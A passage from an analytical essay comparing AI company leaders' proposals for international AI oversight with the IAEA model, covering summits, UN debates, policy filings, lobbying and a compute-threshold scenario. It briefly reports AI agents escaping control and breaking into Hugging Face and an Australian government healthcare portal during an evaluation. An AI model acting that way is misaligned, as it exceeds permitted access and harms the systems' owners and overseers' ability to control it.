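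The fourth promise is strong because a company that kept it would stop work on its best product without waiting for a regulator. But the company would also choose the threshold, run the test and interpret the result. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had used "threshold" for the point at which an international authority would step in, while in Seoul it meant the point at which a company would follow its own plan. The commitments encouraged companies to consult outsiders, including their home governments, when setting thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

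Altman had told the All-In podcast earlier that month that he still wanted an international agency to make sure developers tested their models. In Seoul, OpenAI committed to testing its models itself, but there was some reason to doubt whether that was enough. Four days before the summit opened, Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI after helping to lead its research on controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety there had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The Seoul commitments did not provide for an outside inspector who could have looked into his complaint.

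All five companies had published a safety framework by the Paris summit, though several other signatories had not. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep the overall risk from rising much. Even so, the provision shows a weakness in the arrangement, because it gives the least careful developer some influence over the requirements other companies set for themselves.

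Google's compliance was disputed too. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. They were worded loosely enough for both sides to make a case, and no one had the job of deciding who was right. Even an agency as weak as ICAO, which only audits and publishes the results, could have judged whether Google had complied.

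One reason not to dismiss the commitments is that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, accepted the same terms as OpenAI, although China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the summit. Zhipu's signature did little for US-China relations, since the US government put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

### Two quieter meetings and a "missed opportunity"

The Security Council returned to AI on 19 December 2024, with Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, in the chair. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* describes member states and AI experts discussing the technology's opportunities and risks. One of the experts, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, argued for free, open models that many countries would help to train, and asked governments not to let regulation hold them back. His proposal was closer to CERN than to the IAEA because countries would share the work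 and the results. But CERN is an organisation with a treaty and a budget, while LeCun was asking for cooperation on a product that companies such as Meta already made.

Nine months later, South Korea's president chaired a Council debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, as the expected speakers, but no company executives. The country that holds the Council's presidency arranges these meetings, so the omission is only weak evidence that the companies had lost interest.

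The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 is better evidence of a change in mood. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The French renamed it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, and devoted much of it to investment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, after Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech against excessive regulation. Companies pledged money for data centres and public-interest projects, but made no new joint promise on safety.

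Amodei issued a statement on the last day calling the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and thought the discussions had not matched that pace. He wanted democracies to lead in AI. He also wanted governments to enforce openness about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, and to help outside evaluators measure the dangers. Companies would still have written their own plans, but a government could have punished a company that hid or misdescribed its plan. He did not suggest an international body to enforce this.

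Altman was also in Paris. Just before the summit, he argued in *Le Monde* that Europe had to "allow innovators to innovate" if it wanted growth and jobs. Within the same few days, Amodei wanted national governments to handle enforcement, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a worldwide agreement but did not expect to get one.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Altman brought the IAEA back a year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to the clearest record of his 19 February speech, an automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that the body should be able to respond rapidly when circumstances change. Outlook India's headline described this as a call for a global AI regulator, which is stronger than what he said. In May 2023 he and his colleagues had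 said such a body would likely be needed eventually, and had listed its powers to inspect, audit and restrict. In New Delhi he mentioned only coordination and a rapid response.

The IAEA is an odd model for an agency that must act quickly. Outsiders exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant in August 2002, but the agency's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. A frontier model can be obsolete in a third of that time. A fast AI agency would need to be able to act before its members agreed, perhaps through a director with the power to order a temporary halt. Governments have never given the head of the IAEA comparable power, and Altman did not explain how he would persuade them to give it to the head of an AI agency.

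Much of the speech instead argued for spreading AI widely. Altman thought early forms of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He most feared that one company or country would control superintelligence, which "could lead to ruin". To avoid that one enormous failure, he accepted that some things would go wrong if AI were spread widely. He expected, for instance, that powerful open-source biology models would help people create new pathogens, and that society would have to build defences against them.

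An agency is compatible with wide distribution if it monitors only the few largest projects and everyone may use the results. But such an agency would do nothing about the pathogens, since open models run on other people's computers. Altman also said that people would probably need superintelligence to help work out new ways of governing it. He may be right, but some of the rules would then come after superintelligence already existed.

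In New Delhi, leading developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI jointly volunteered to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effect on jobs, and to improve testing in more languages. Both commitments are useful, particularly in India, where Altman said more than 100 million people use ChatGPT every week, but neither addressed outside inspection of companies such as OpenAI. The day after Altman spoke, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

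### The G7 in France, June 2026

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at their June 2026 summit. According to SiliconANGLE, company executives discussed common standards for advanced models with the leaders, and people at the talks said the idea of an international forum came from Altman. Hassabis and Amodei called for a US-led coalition. Two weeks later, Altman described his proposed forum in detail in a newspaper article.

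The G7 had already published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and since early 2025 companies have been able to use an OECD questionnaire to report how they follow it. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but they write the answers themselves and nobody checks them, so a forum that only agreed on standards would add fairly little to what the G7 had. Altman's version added access to the technology as a reward.

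The other leaders were thinking about access for a different reason. The US government had frozen Anthropic's strongest models that month, and OpenAI agreed to offer its upcoming GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government had approved, SiliconANGLE reported. The order against Anthropic seems to have been in force while the G7 leaders were meeting. An international forum might have given Canada, France or Japan a say in decisions that the US government was making alone. The US had less to gain from a forum because it could already block a model overnight.

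### The Security Council, September 2026

By September the Council had a concrete case to discuss, because OpenAI had lost control of agents that broke into Hugging Face two months earlier. France called the meeting for 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bengio was the first of four people to brief the members, as co-chair of an international scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly had created the year before. OpenAI's Altman spoke next, followed by Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, both by video.

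Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to share incident reports. Altman said he largely agreed but saw two main dangers, loss of control and concentration of power. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

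Altman wanted common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc reported that he wanted the standards to suit developers of both open and closed models, without protecting the leading companies. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new threats.

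Altman also appealed to history, saying that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He had made the same argument in July, citing the IAEA. News reports of this speech do not mention an agency. Countries can verify one another's compliance without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. But with 15 governments at the table and many more outside it, somebody would have to collect the evidence and decide whether it met the standard.

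An announcement that day illustrated his point about reporting. *Altman and Amodei Performed Their Stop-Us-From-Murdering-the-World Routine* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government healthcare data portal in June, apparently while looking for an answer during an evaluation. The public learned of the break-in about three months after it happened, whereas an international rule could have set a reporting deadline of days.

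Amodei called AI the most important global security issue. He warned of misuse, especially by terrorists making biological weapons, and of models that their developers can no longer control. He told the Council that managing these risks had "an industry-wide and global scale", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", he added. This was a notable change of tone, since he had spent two years asking Washington to extend its lead over China.

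Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems of evaluation and verification through which states could assess frontier AI and check compliance. The ban would be easier to sign, because nearly every country has already promised not to make biological weapons under a convention that took effect in 1975. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. A ban on AI-made weapons would also do little without verification.

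Both men repeated that their companies would slow down if safety required it. ABC News reported that both had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. A company can release one model and still delay the next, so the releases don't prove that the men were insincere, but outsiders can tell little from the promise alone. Pearl treated the appearance as a familiar performance in which the two men ask the world to stop them from building what they are building. He also noted that they don't get along, which gives their agreement a little more weight.

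The governments disagreed more than the executives did. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said fast progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. Russia's position would allow an agency like ICAO but not an inspectorate, and the American position seems to rule out both. Either government could also veto anything the Security Council tried to impose.

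Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, offered the most definite next step when he told the Council that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot bind them.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

Six countries and ten companies signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that the text was too weak.

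The promise to share alerts is close to what Altman and Bengio had asked for at the Security Council less than seven weeks earlier, and companies can keep it without waiting for a treaty. Its value depends on what counts as serious and how soon a company has to send an alert. Without a deadline, a company could wait a long time. "Where appropriate" is a similar problem, because a company with something to hide may decide that an outside test is not appropriate.

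In Paris, the companies promised more openness to outsiders than they had in Seoul, but less restraint. In Seoul they had promised not to release a model whose risks they could not control. There were also fewer signatories. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul but did not sign in Paris. The United States and China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, did not join either.

### Why the companies signed less than their leaders asked for

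Only governments can found an international agency, so companies could not have created one by signing a text at a summit. The host government drafts most of these texts and wants as many signatories as possible. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman wanted an agency, signed the same text in Seoul as Meta, which opposed one, and IBM, which preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. A text they could all accept was bound to fall well short of what Altman was asking for.

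That excuse has limits, because the companies could have agreed without a treaty on a shared threshold, a fixed number of days for outside testing before a release, or an independent panel to rule on complaints like the one against Google. At the summits they agreed to none of these. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators access and the planned Standards Authority both go further, but neither came out of a summit.

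Leaders' views also did not predict what their companies would sign. Hassabis has been the most persistent advocate of international oversight among the five companies' leaders, but Google did not sign the Paris Call. Anthropic signed it, although Amodei has never asked for an international inspectorate.

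## Do the companies' official filings match their leaders' words?

Companies write their own filings, usually with legal review, and send them to officials who can act on them. Host governments, by contrast, drafted most of the texts that companies signed at the summits. In March 2025 all five companies answered the same request from the White House. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not ask for an international agency to inspect AI, and press accounts of the Microsoft and Meta filings do not mention one. Sam Altman had wanted such an agency in May 2024, and Demis Hassabis called for one again in April 2025.

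### One request, five answers

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan three days after taking office in January 2025, and his science office asked the public what to put in it. According to NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), the plan was meant to sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The government later posted 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025).

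Anthropic filed on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google on 13 March. Microsoft and Meta did not publish their full filings that month. Axios saw a summary of Microsoft's, and Meta gave its text to the newsletter Platformer. The table's answers for those two companies come from journalists' accounts, which cover only the main requests, so a company marked "not reported" may still have raised the subject.

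| Did the company ask for... | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international inspecting body? | No | No | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shared standards among allies? | Yes, to protect data centres and technology | Yes, for frontier models | Only matching export controls | Not reported | Not reported |
| Export controls? | Yes, with more countries free of chip limits | Yes, but "balanced" | Yes, and tighter | Yes, with more countries free of chip limits | Opposed them for open models |
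| Federal preemption? | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported | Complained about differing state rules |
| National testing? | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary | Yes, and compulsory if the evidence calls for it | Supported the standards institute NIST | Not reported |
| Closest thing to a global institution | "A Compact for AI among US allies and partner nations" | "an international norm of 'home government' testing" | "government-to-government agreements" against chip smuggling | None reported | None reported |

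### OpenAI's compact

In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency able to take away a developer's licence. In its March filing, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies deal with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about new capabilities and test models on its own secure premises. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. As an example of a law to override, it cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed the previous autumn.

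OpenAI was giving up little in this bargain. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that most of the top companies had already volunteered for government testing under President Biden. The new part was what they would receive in return.

The Compact for AI is one of several ideas in the filing's infrastructure chapter. Under it, allied countries would get easier access to capital and supply chains for building data centres, and would agree on "some common standards to safeguard data centers and the technology". OpenAI hoped the compact would grow into a worldwide network of US partner countries that could compete with China's network.

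The authority that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed in 2023 would have covered any project above a threshold, including Chinese ones. The compact would exclude China by design. Its standards seem meant mainly to prevent theft and spying, and it would do nothing about a model that was dangerous in its owner's hands. OpenAI also wanted Washington to coordinate "global bans" on Huawei's chips, and to let countries buy American chips without a cap if they committed to democratic principles for AI.

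### Google's home-government testing

Google's idea was closer to a system of international oversight. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google proposed that a developer whose model had abilities critical to national security should work with its own government on a few narrow, rigorous tests. Other countries would accept the result and let the model into their markets without testing it again, an approach Google called "test once, run everywhere". Google also wanted the United States and "aligned countries" to agree on risk thresholds and security protocols for frontier models.

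This resembles the mutual recognition that Microsoft proposed in 2024, and it would meet Nick Clegg's complaint about companies having to go through a separate process in every country. But it is nearly the reverse of an inspectorate such as the IAEA, which exists because countries will not take another government's word about its nuclear programme. Under Google's norm, countries would have to take another government's word about AI, and a French or Indian regulator would have less reason to build the expertise to check an American model for itself. The system would be more credible if somebody audited the national testers, as ICAO audits aviation authorities, but Google did not suggest this.

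Google also complained that AI policy had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and said governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. An IAEA for AI would be a regulatory checkpoint. Hassabis was still recommending bodies like CERN and the IAEA that April. Google's filing and Hassabis's interviews could both be sincere, since people within a company can disagree. But the filing carries the company's name, so an official who read both would reasonably have taken the filing as Google's position.

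### Anthropic's conditions on chips

Anthropic's filing came closest to matching its leader's words, partly because Dario Amodei had never asked for an inspectorate. Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute and expand its capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. If the evidence showed critical risks to national security, it wrote, developers "should be required" to test for them. In 2023, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests without that condition. The filing does not ask for federal preemption. It also leaves out the scientific panel that Amodei proposed in October 2023, though a footnote cites the International AI Safety Report, which does much the same job.

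Most of Anthropic's international requests concerned chips. It wanted to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip it considered weaker for training but excellent for running models. It also wanted to lower the number of chips most countries could order without review from 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. It proposed that any country at high risk of smuggling should sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to bring its export controls into line with America's, take measures against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

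Similarly, the United States has long required foreign governments to sign a cooperation agreement before their countries can buy American nuclear reactors. For countries without nuclear weapons, those agreements require IAEA safeguards. Anthropic's version has conditions but no independent inspector, so the United States would judge whether a country had met them. Even so, Anthropic's version would bind foreign governments, unlike the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call, and would help a later agency locate the chips.

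### Microsoft and Meta

In its filing, Microsoft mostly asked for faster permits for data centres and power projects, a stronger grid, worker training and access to data, according to the summary in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). It also asked for protection against AI fraud and support for NIST. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Microsoft mentioned its investment of more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. According to Meyer, Microsoft made its requests on chip exports in a separate post by Brad Smith, who wanted more countries in the top tier of the Biden administration's chip rule and more money to enforce its security standards.

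The accounts do not mention licences for data centres or the network of national testing institutes that Microsoft had designed in detail the year before. A small part of that plan remains in the support for NIST.

Meta used most of its filing to defend models that anyone can download. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes the company's argument that restricting exports of such models would take the United States out of the AI race with China, and that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would then set the standard "on which the world builds". PYMNTS reported that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models, warned that differing state rules would raise costs, and asked for an executive order declaring that training AI on public data was fair use under copyright law.

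Meta had made nearly the same case a year earlier, arguing in a filing to the Commerce Department that the United States could embed its values in AI by making American technology the standard for developers around the world (Meta, 2024). Meta's filings therefore match Mark Zuckerberg's essays well. To the extent that the company had a global vision, it was of many countries using the same American software without supervision.

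All five companies also filed jointly through a coalition called AI Progress (2025), whose other members were Amazon, Cohere and Midjourney. The filing was about copyright, since the members all wanted to keep training models under existing American law. Anthropic did not raise copyright in its own filing. A company can evidently pursue an important issue through a trade group, so omitting it from one document doesn't prove that the company has dropped it.

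### Was there room to ask for an agency?

The filings may leave out an agency because the companies did not want one enough to spend effort on it. Or the companies may only have been answering the question that officials asked, which was how to keep America dominant. In Paris a month before the filing deadline, Vice President Vance had attacked excessive regulation, and a lobbyist who proposed letting foreign inspectors into American data centres would have achieved nothing.

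Anthropic's filing supports the idea that companies wrote to suit their reader. Platformer compared Anthropic's tactics to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI risks as national security risks. Every company adjusted its vocabulary in some way. OpenAI praised freedom throughout, and Google quoted Vance approvingly in its second paragraph.

Still, the request invited comments on any relevant AI policy and listed many examples, including technical and safety standards, export controls and "international collaboration". Respondents raised subjects that had little to do with dominance. Google wanted to make bad patents easier to challenge, OpenAI wanted to change the tax rules for education savings accounts, and Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask Americans how much time they spend using AI.

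Other filers did ask for international cooperation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, wanted the US AI Safety Institute to work with foreign partners on incident reporting and safety benchmarks for open models, according to a table compiled by Just Security. Amazon urged Washington to promote international standards, and the French company Mistral wanted more multinational partnerships, according to PYMNTS. None of these proposals calls for an agency like the IAEA, but a company that still wanted one could easily have added a sentence about it.

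The audience also can't explain requests that would work against an agency. If Google had only left an agency out of its filing, that would reveal little about its views. But it asked Washington to oppose foreign governments' duplicate tests and compulsory disclosures, both of which an international inspector would probably need.

In the spring of 2023, the Commerce Department asked for comments on how audits and assessments could make AI accountable. The filings OpenAI and Google sent in reply both matched what their leaders or policy staff were saying in public at the time. The department had not proposed licences, but OpenAI's filing that June supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that cloud providers could help enforce the rules. Google's filing argued against a Department of AI.

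Soon after OpenAI stopped asking for licences in its filings, Altman stopped asking for them in person. Eight weeks after the March 2025 filing, he testified against slowing the industry down. OpenAI's filings have therefore been a fairly good guide to its position on national rules, but a weaker one on the international agency, because neither request was really about one. OpenAI filed again with the White House science office in October 2025, in a letter largely about electricity.

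### The United Nations did ask

The UN's advisory body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and invited comments on it. The report listed the jobs that international institutions might do, from reviewing the science to monitoring and enforcing binding rules. A company that wanted an inspectorate could have said so in its comments without worrying about how the White House would react.

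A company's comments to the UN would help show whether it left an international agency out of its White House filing because of the audience or because it didn't want one. If it had backed an enforcement agency at the UN, the audience would be a good explanation for the omission. If it had recommended only a scientific panel and voluntary standards, the omission would look like a real preference.

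The advisory body's membership is weaker evidence, because all its members served in a personal capacity. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Google's Manyika and Microsoft's Crampton. In September 2024, the body declined to recommend an agency in its final report. That same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that committed them to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The companies' leaders had asked for the panel more often than for anything else on the UN's list, so they got part of what they wanted.

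### Europe's existing regulator

The closest thing to an international AI agency with real powers is the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, which the EU's 27 members agreed on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI's leaders had listed several of those powers in May 2023. The Commission cannot inspect a model that nobody offers in the EU, and it has no authority over Chinese or American military projects. But the companies' dealings with it show how they behave when foreign officials can overrule them.

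OpenAI's early record in the EU was awkward. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that the company had lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act. In a paper for European officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways, and that the strictest duties should fall on those uses. The text that the European Parliament later adopted did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

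Critics contrasted this with Altman's world tour that spring, when he was asking governments to regulate AI. The contrast is weaker than it first appeared, because OpenAI wrote the paper in September 2022, eight months before its leaders proposed an international authority. The two positions are also compatible, because the 2023 proposal exempted GPT-4 and so would have exempted GPT-3 too.

The pattern still reflects poorly on OpenAI, which in both cases supported strict rules for models that did not exist but resisted them for the models it was selling. On 24 May 2023, two days after the post on superintelligence, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

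In July 2025, the EU finished a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models could follow to show that they were obeying the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories that make the most capable models agree to assess severe risks, let outside evaluators test their models and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe.

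Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, so refusing did not exempt it from inspection. The refusal is consistent with the company's other statements about outside control.

Google signed the European code four months after asking Washington to resist foreign rules. OpenAI also signed, although it had asked the White House, in a passage about copyright, to stop "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". The White House filings were therefore a poor guide to what the companies would accept from a regulator that controlled a large market. They will probably accept inspections they cannot avoid. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of an international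 agency, but governments would have to create one without much help from the industry.

### Where the money went

OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. The disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so the totals mainly show that OpenAI had started to take federal policy seriously. Altman personally gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration, and Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million in company money.

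The donors' aims are clearer from their election spending. In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The group wants one national framework for AI in place of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. A month later Meta announced its own group to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

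Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong federal rules. The donation is consistent with Anthropic's March 2025 filing, which did not ask for preemption of state laws, and with Amodei's later insistence that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

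Brockman's donations are the hardest to reconcile with his public statements. He signed OpenAI's proposal for an international authority in May 2023 and its call for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. Between the two, he paid for a campaign against politicians who wanted to regulate the same companies more modestly. He could fairly answer that fifty sets of state rules are a bad way to control a global technology, and that his donations were personal. But the United States can join an IAEA-style treaty only with the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a donor who badly wanted one would have reason to spend money on finding senators who would vote for it.

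### Have the 2026 proposals reached the filings?

The leaders have mostly taken their 2026 proposals to newspapers, their own websites, the G7 and the Security Council. Those are good places to win support, but officials drafting a law or treaty need more detail. A filing that proposed Altman's forum would name the states that should found it, set out its budget and explain what it could do to a company that refused to cooperate. It would also commit OpenAI, whereas an op-ed mainly commits Altman.

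Some of the proposals have gone beyond speeches. Most tellingly, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for a federal supervisor over their planned Standards Authority, which would put an authority above the companies themselves, though a national rather than an international one.

Most of the year's industry documents were not about an international agency. According to SiliconANGLE, technology companies published an open letter on Nvidia's website in the summer, with backing from Microsoft, Meta and IBM, after a report that some officials wanted to limit the use of open-weight models. In the copy hosted by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argued that America's leadership would depend more on "a strong, open ecosystem" than on any single frontier model. They organised quickly because a rule seemed likely to hurt their business. An international agency would not affect their plans in this way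 until a government began to draft one.

The leaders' 2026 proposals resemble what their companies had already put in official filings. The American testing body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 is much closer to the home-government testing in Google's March 2025 filing than to the laboratory and auditor he described in 2023. Altman's US-led forum would give technology to countries that followed its rules, much as OpenAI's compact and chip tiers would have. Amodei's alliance of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, as Anthropic had asked in its filing.

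The leaders may have arrived at the same ideas as their policy staff, or the staff may have been drafting what the leaders already believed. Either way, by March 2025 the companies' filings were a better guide to the 2026 proposals than what Altman and Hassabis had said in 2023. The main exception is the coordinated slowdown that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all supported in 2026. None of the three full filings contains anything like it, and it is the part of the leaders' proposals that would cost their companies the most.

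## How close are the 2026 proposals to an IAEA?

None of the leaders' 2026 proposals would create an IAEA for AI, though each contains a part of one. Altman's forum would have governments as members, but he has not described any inspectors. Amodei's evaluators would see more of a company than IAEA inspectors see of most nuclear plants, but no international body would send them. Hassabis's standards body could eventually keep a model off the American market, a power the IAEA has never had over a reactor. Of the designs discussed here, only the one in OpenAI's May 2023 post would give an international organisation both inspectors and the power to restrict what they inspect.

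| | IAEA | OpenAI's text, 2023 | Altman's forum, 2026 | Hassabis's body, 2026 | Amodei's three steps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 states | Unspecified | Governments, led by the US, and independent experts | No member states; an American body with independent experts on its board | No organisation; companies, then democracies, then perhaps others |
| Funding | Dues from member states | Unspecified | Not reported | Mostly AI companies | No shared body to fund |
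| Trigger | Having nuclear material | Capability, or resources such as computing power | Not reported | Benchmark scores | Being a frontier company |
| Inspection rights | Agreed checks, plus short-notice visits where a state accepts them | Inspections and compulsory audits | None reported | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Employee-like access for outside evaluators, voluntary so far |
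| Power to stop | None, beyond withdrawing its own help | Limits on deployment, and perhaps on yearly growth | Not reported | Later, a bar on US release; perhaps a coordinated slowdown | Limits that companies agree on; since November, a proposed government power to block training |
| China's place | Member, with checks only on sites it volunteers | Unspecified, though "any effort" would include Chinese ones | Possible member | No seat, but its models would need to pass to enter the US market | Talks, with export controls still in force |
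| Enforcement | Report to the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes | Unspecified | Loss of access to the technology | Loss of the US market | National law at home, nothing yet abroad |

Altman's forum most resembles the IAEA in the bargain it offers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as an IAEA for AI that would certify countries and companies, which would gain access to frontier models and markets by complying. States accepted nuclear safeguards partly in return for similar benefits.

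OpenAI has also been more open than its rivals to China's membership. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led body that included China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quotes him as wanting countries "including China, potentially" to take part. Altman's July offer to countries that "follow the rules" would presumably cover China too, but following rules written by another country is much less attractive than voting on them, as China can on the IAEA's board.

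By September OpenAI was describing something closer to ICAO. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for "compatible international approaches" to measuring what models can do, keeping people in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. Compatible rules would leave each government to police its own companies.

The body Hassabis proposes would also be funded differently from the IAEA. He wants companies to supply most of the computing hardware and technical staff for testing, SiliconANGLE reported, so the body would depend on them for its tools as well as its budget. The IAEA also gets its money from the states it inspects, but a formula sets each state's share, so a state that dislikes a finding can pay late but can't negotiate a smaller bill.

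### Two companies over the threshold

Suppose that an American company and a Chinese company each start training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, the level at which the US government once asked for reports. Each uses 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a large training run. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

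The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Anyone who wants to intervene during training would have about three months to notice the run, investigate and act.

**OpenAI's 2023 authority** would cover both companies as soon as they passed the threshold. Its inspectors could learn of the runs from chip sales and electricity use, then demand an audit and restrict the release. If the American or Chinese company locked them out, the authority would have to ask Washington or Beijing, respectively, for help. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if a government sided with its own company. Under the IAEA's procedure, the case could go to the Security Council, where both governments have a veto, and the model would be finished long before the vote.

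An exact copy of the IAEA would be even weaker. China and the United States would each choose which data centres to offer for inspection, as they do with nuclear sites, and could leave out those where they train AI models.

If China had joined Altman's forum, the forum would expect both companies to meet its standards. If a company refused, it or its country would lose access to the technology, which matters little to two companies that are building it themselves. If China had not joined, the forum would probably learn of the Chinese training run only when the company announced the model.

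**Hassabis's body** would require nothing of either company during the 96 days, because it applies its benchmarks to finished models. The American company would share its model up to 30 days before release. While the scheme was voluntary, the company could refuse and lose only some prestige. Once it became mandatory, a company that refused could not release its model in the United States. The Chinese company would face the same choice if it wanted American customers, but it could instead publish the weights in China and let Americans download them. Neither company would need to pass a release test for a model it used only internally.

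Amodei's evaluators would be inside the American company when the training run began if the company had let them in, as Anthropic has. A rival could refuse, but under the legislation Amodei outlined in November, the government could block its training run. Nobody would be inside the Chinese company unless Beijing had agreed, so the United States would have to rely on its intelligence services and records of chip sales. Its main response would be to tighten export controls. A Chinese refusal would also shorten the slowdown in America, because Amodei limits it to the length of the American lead.

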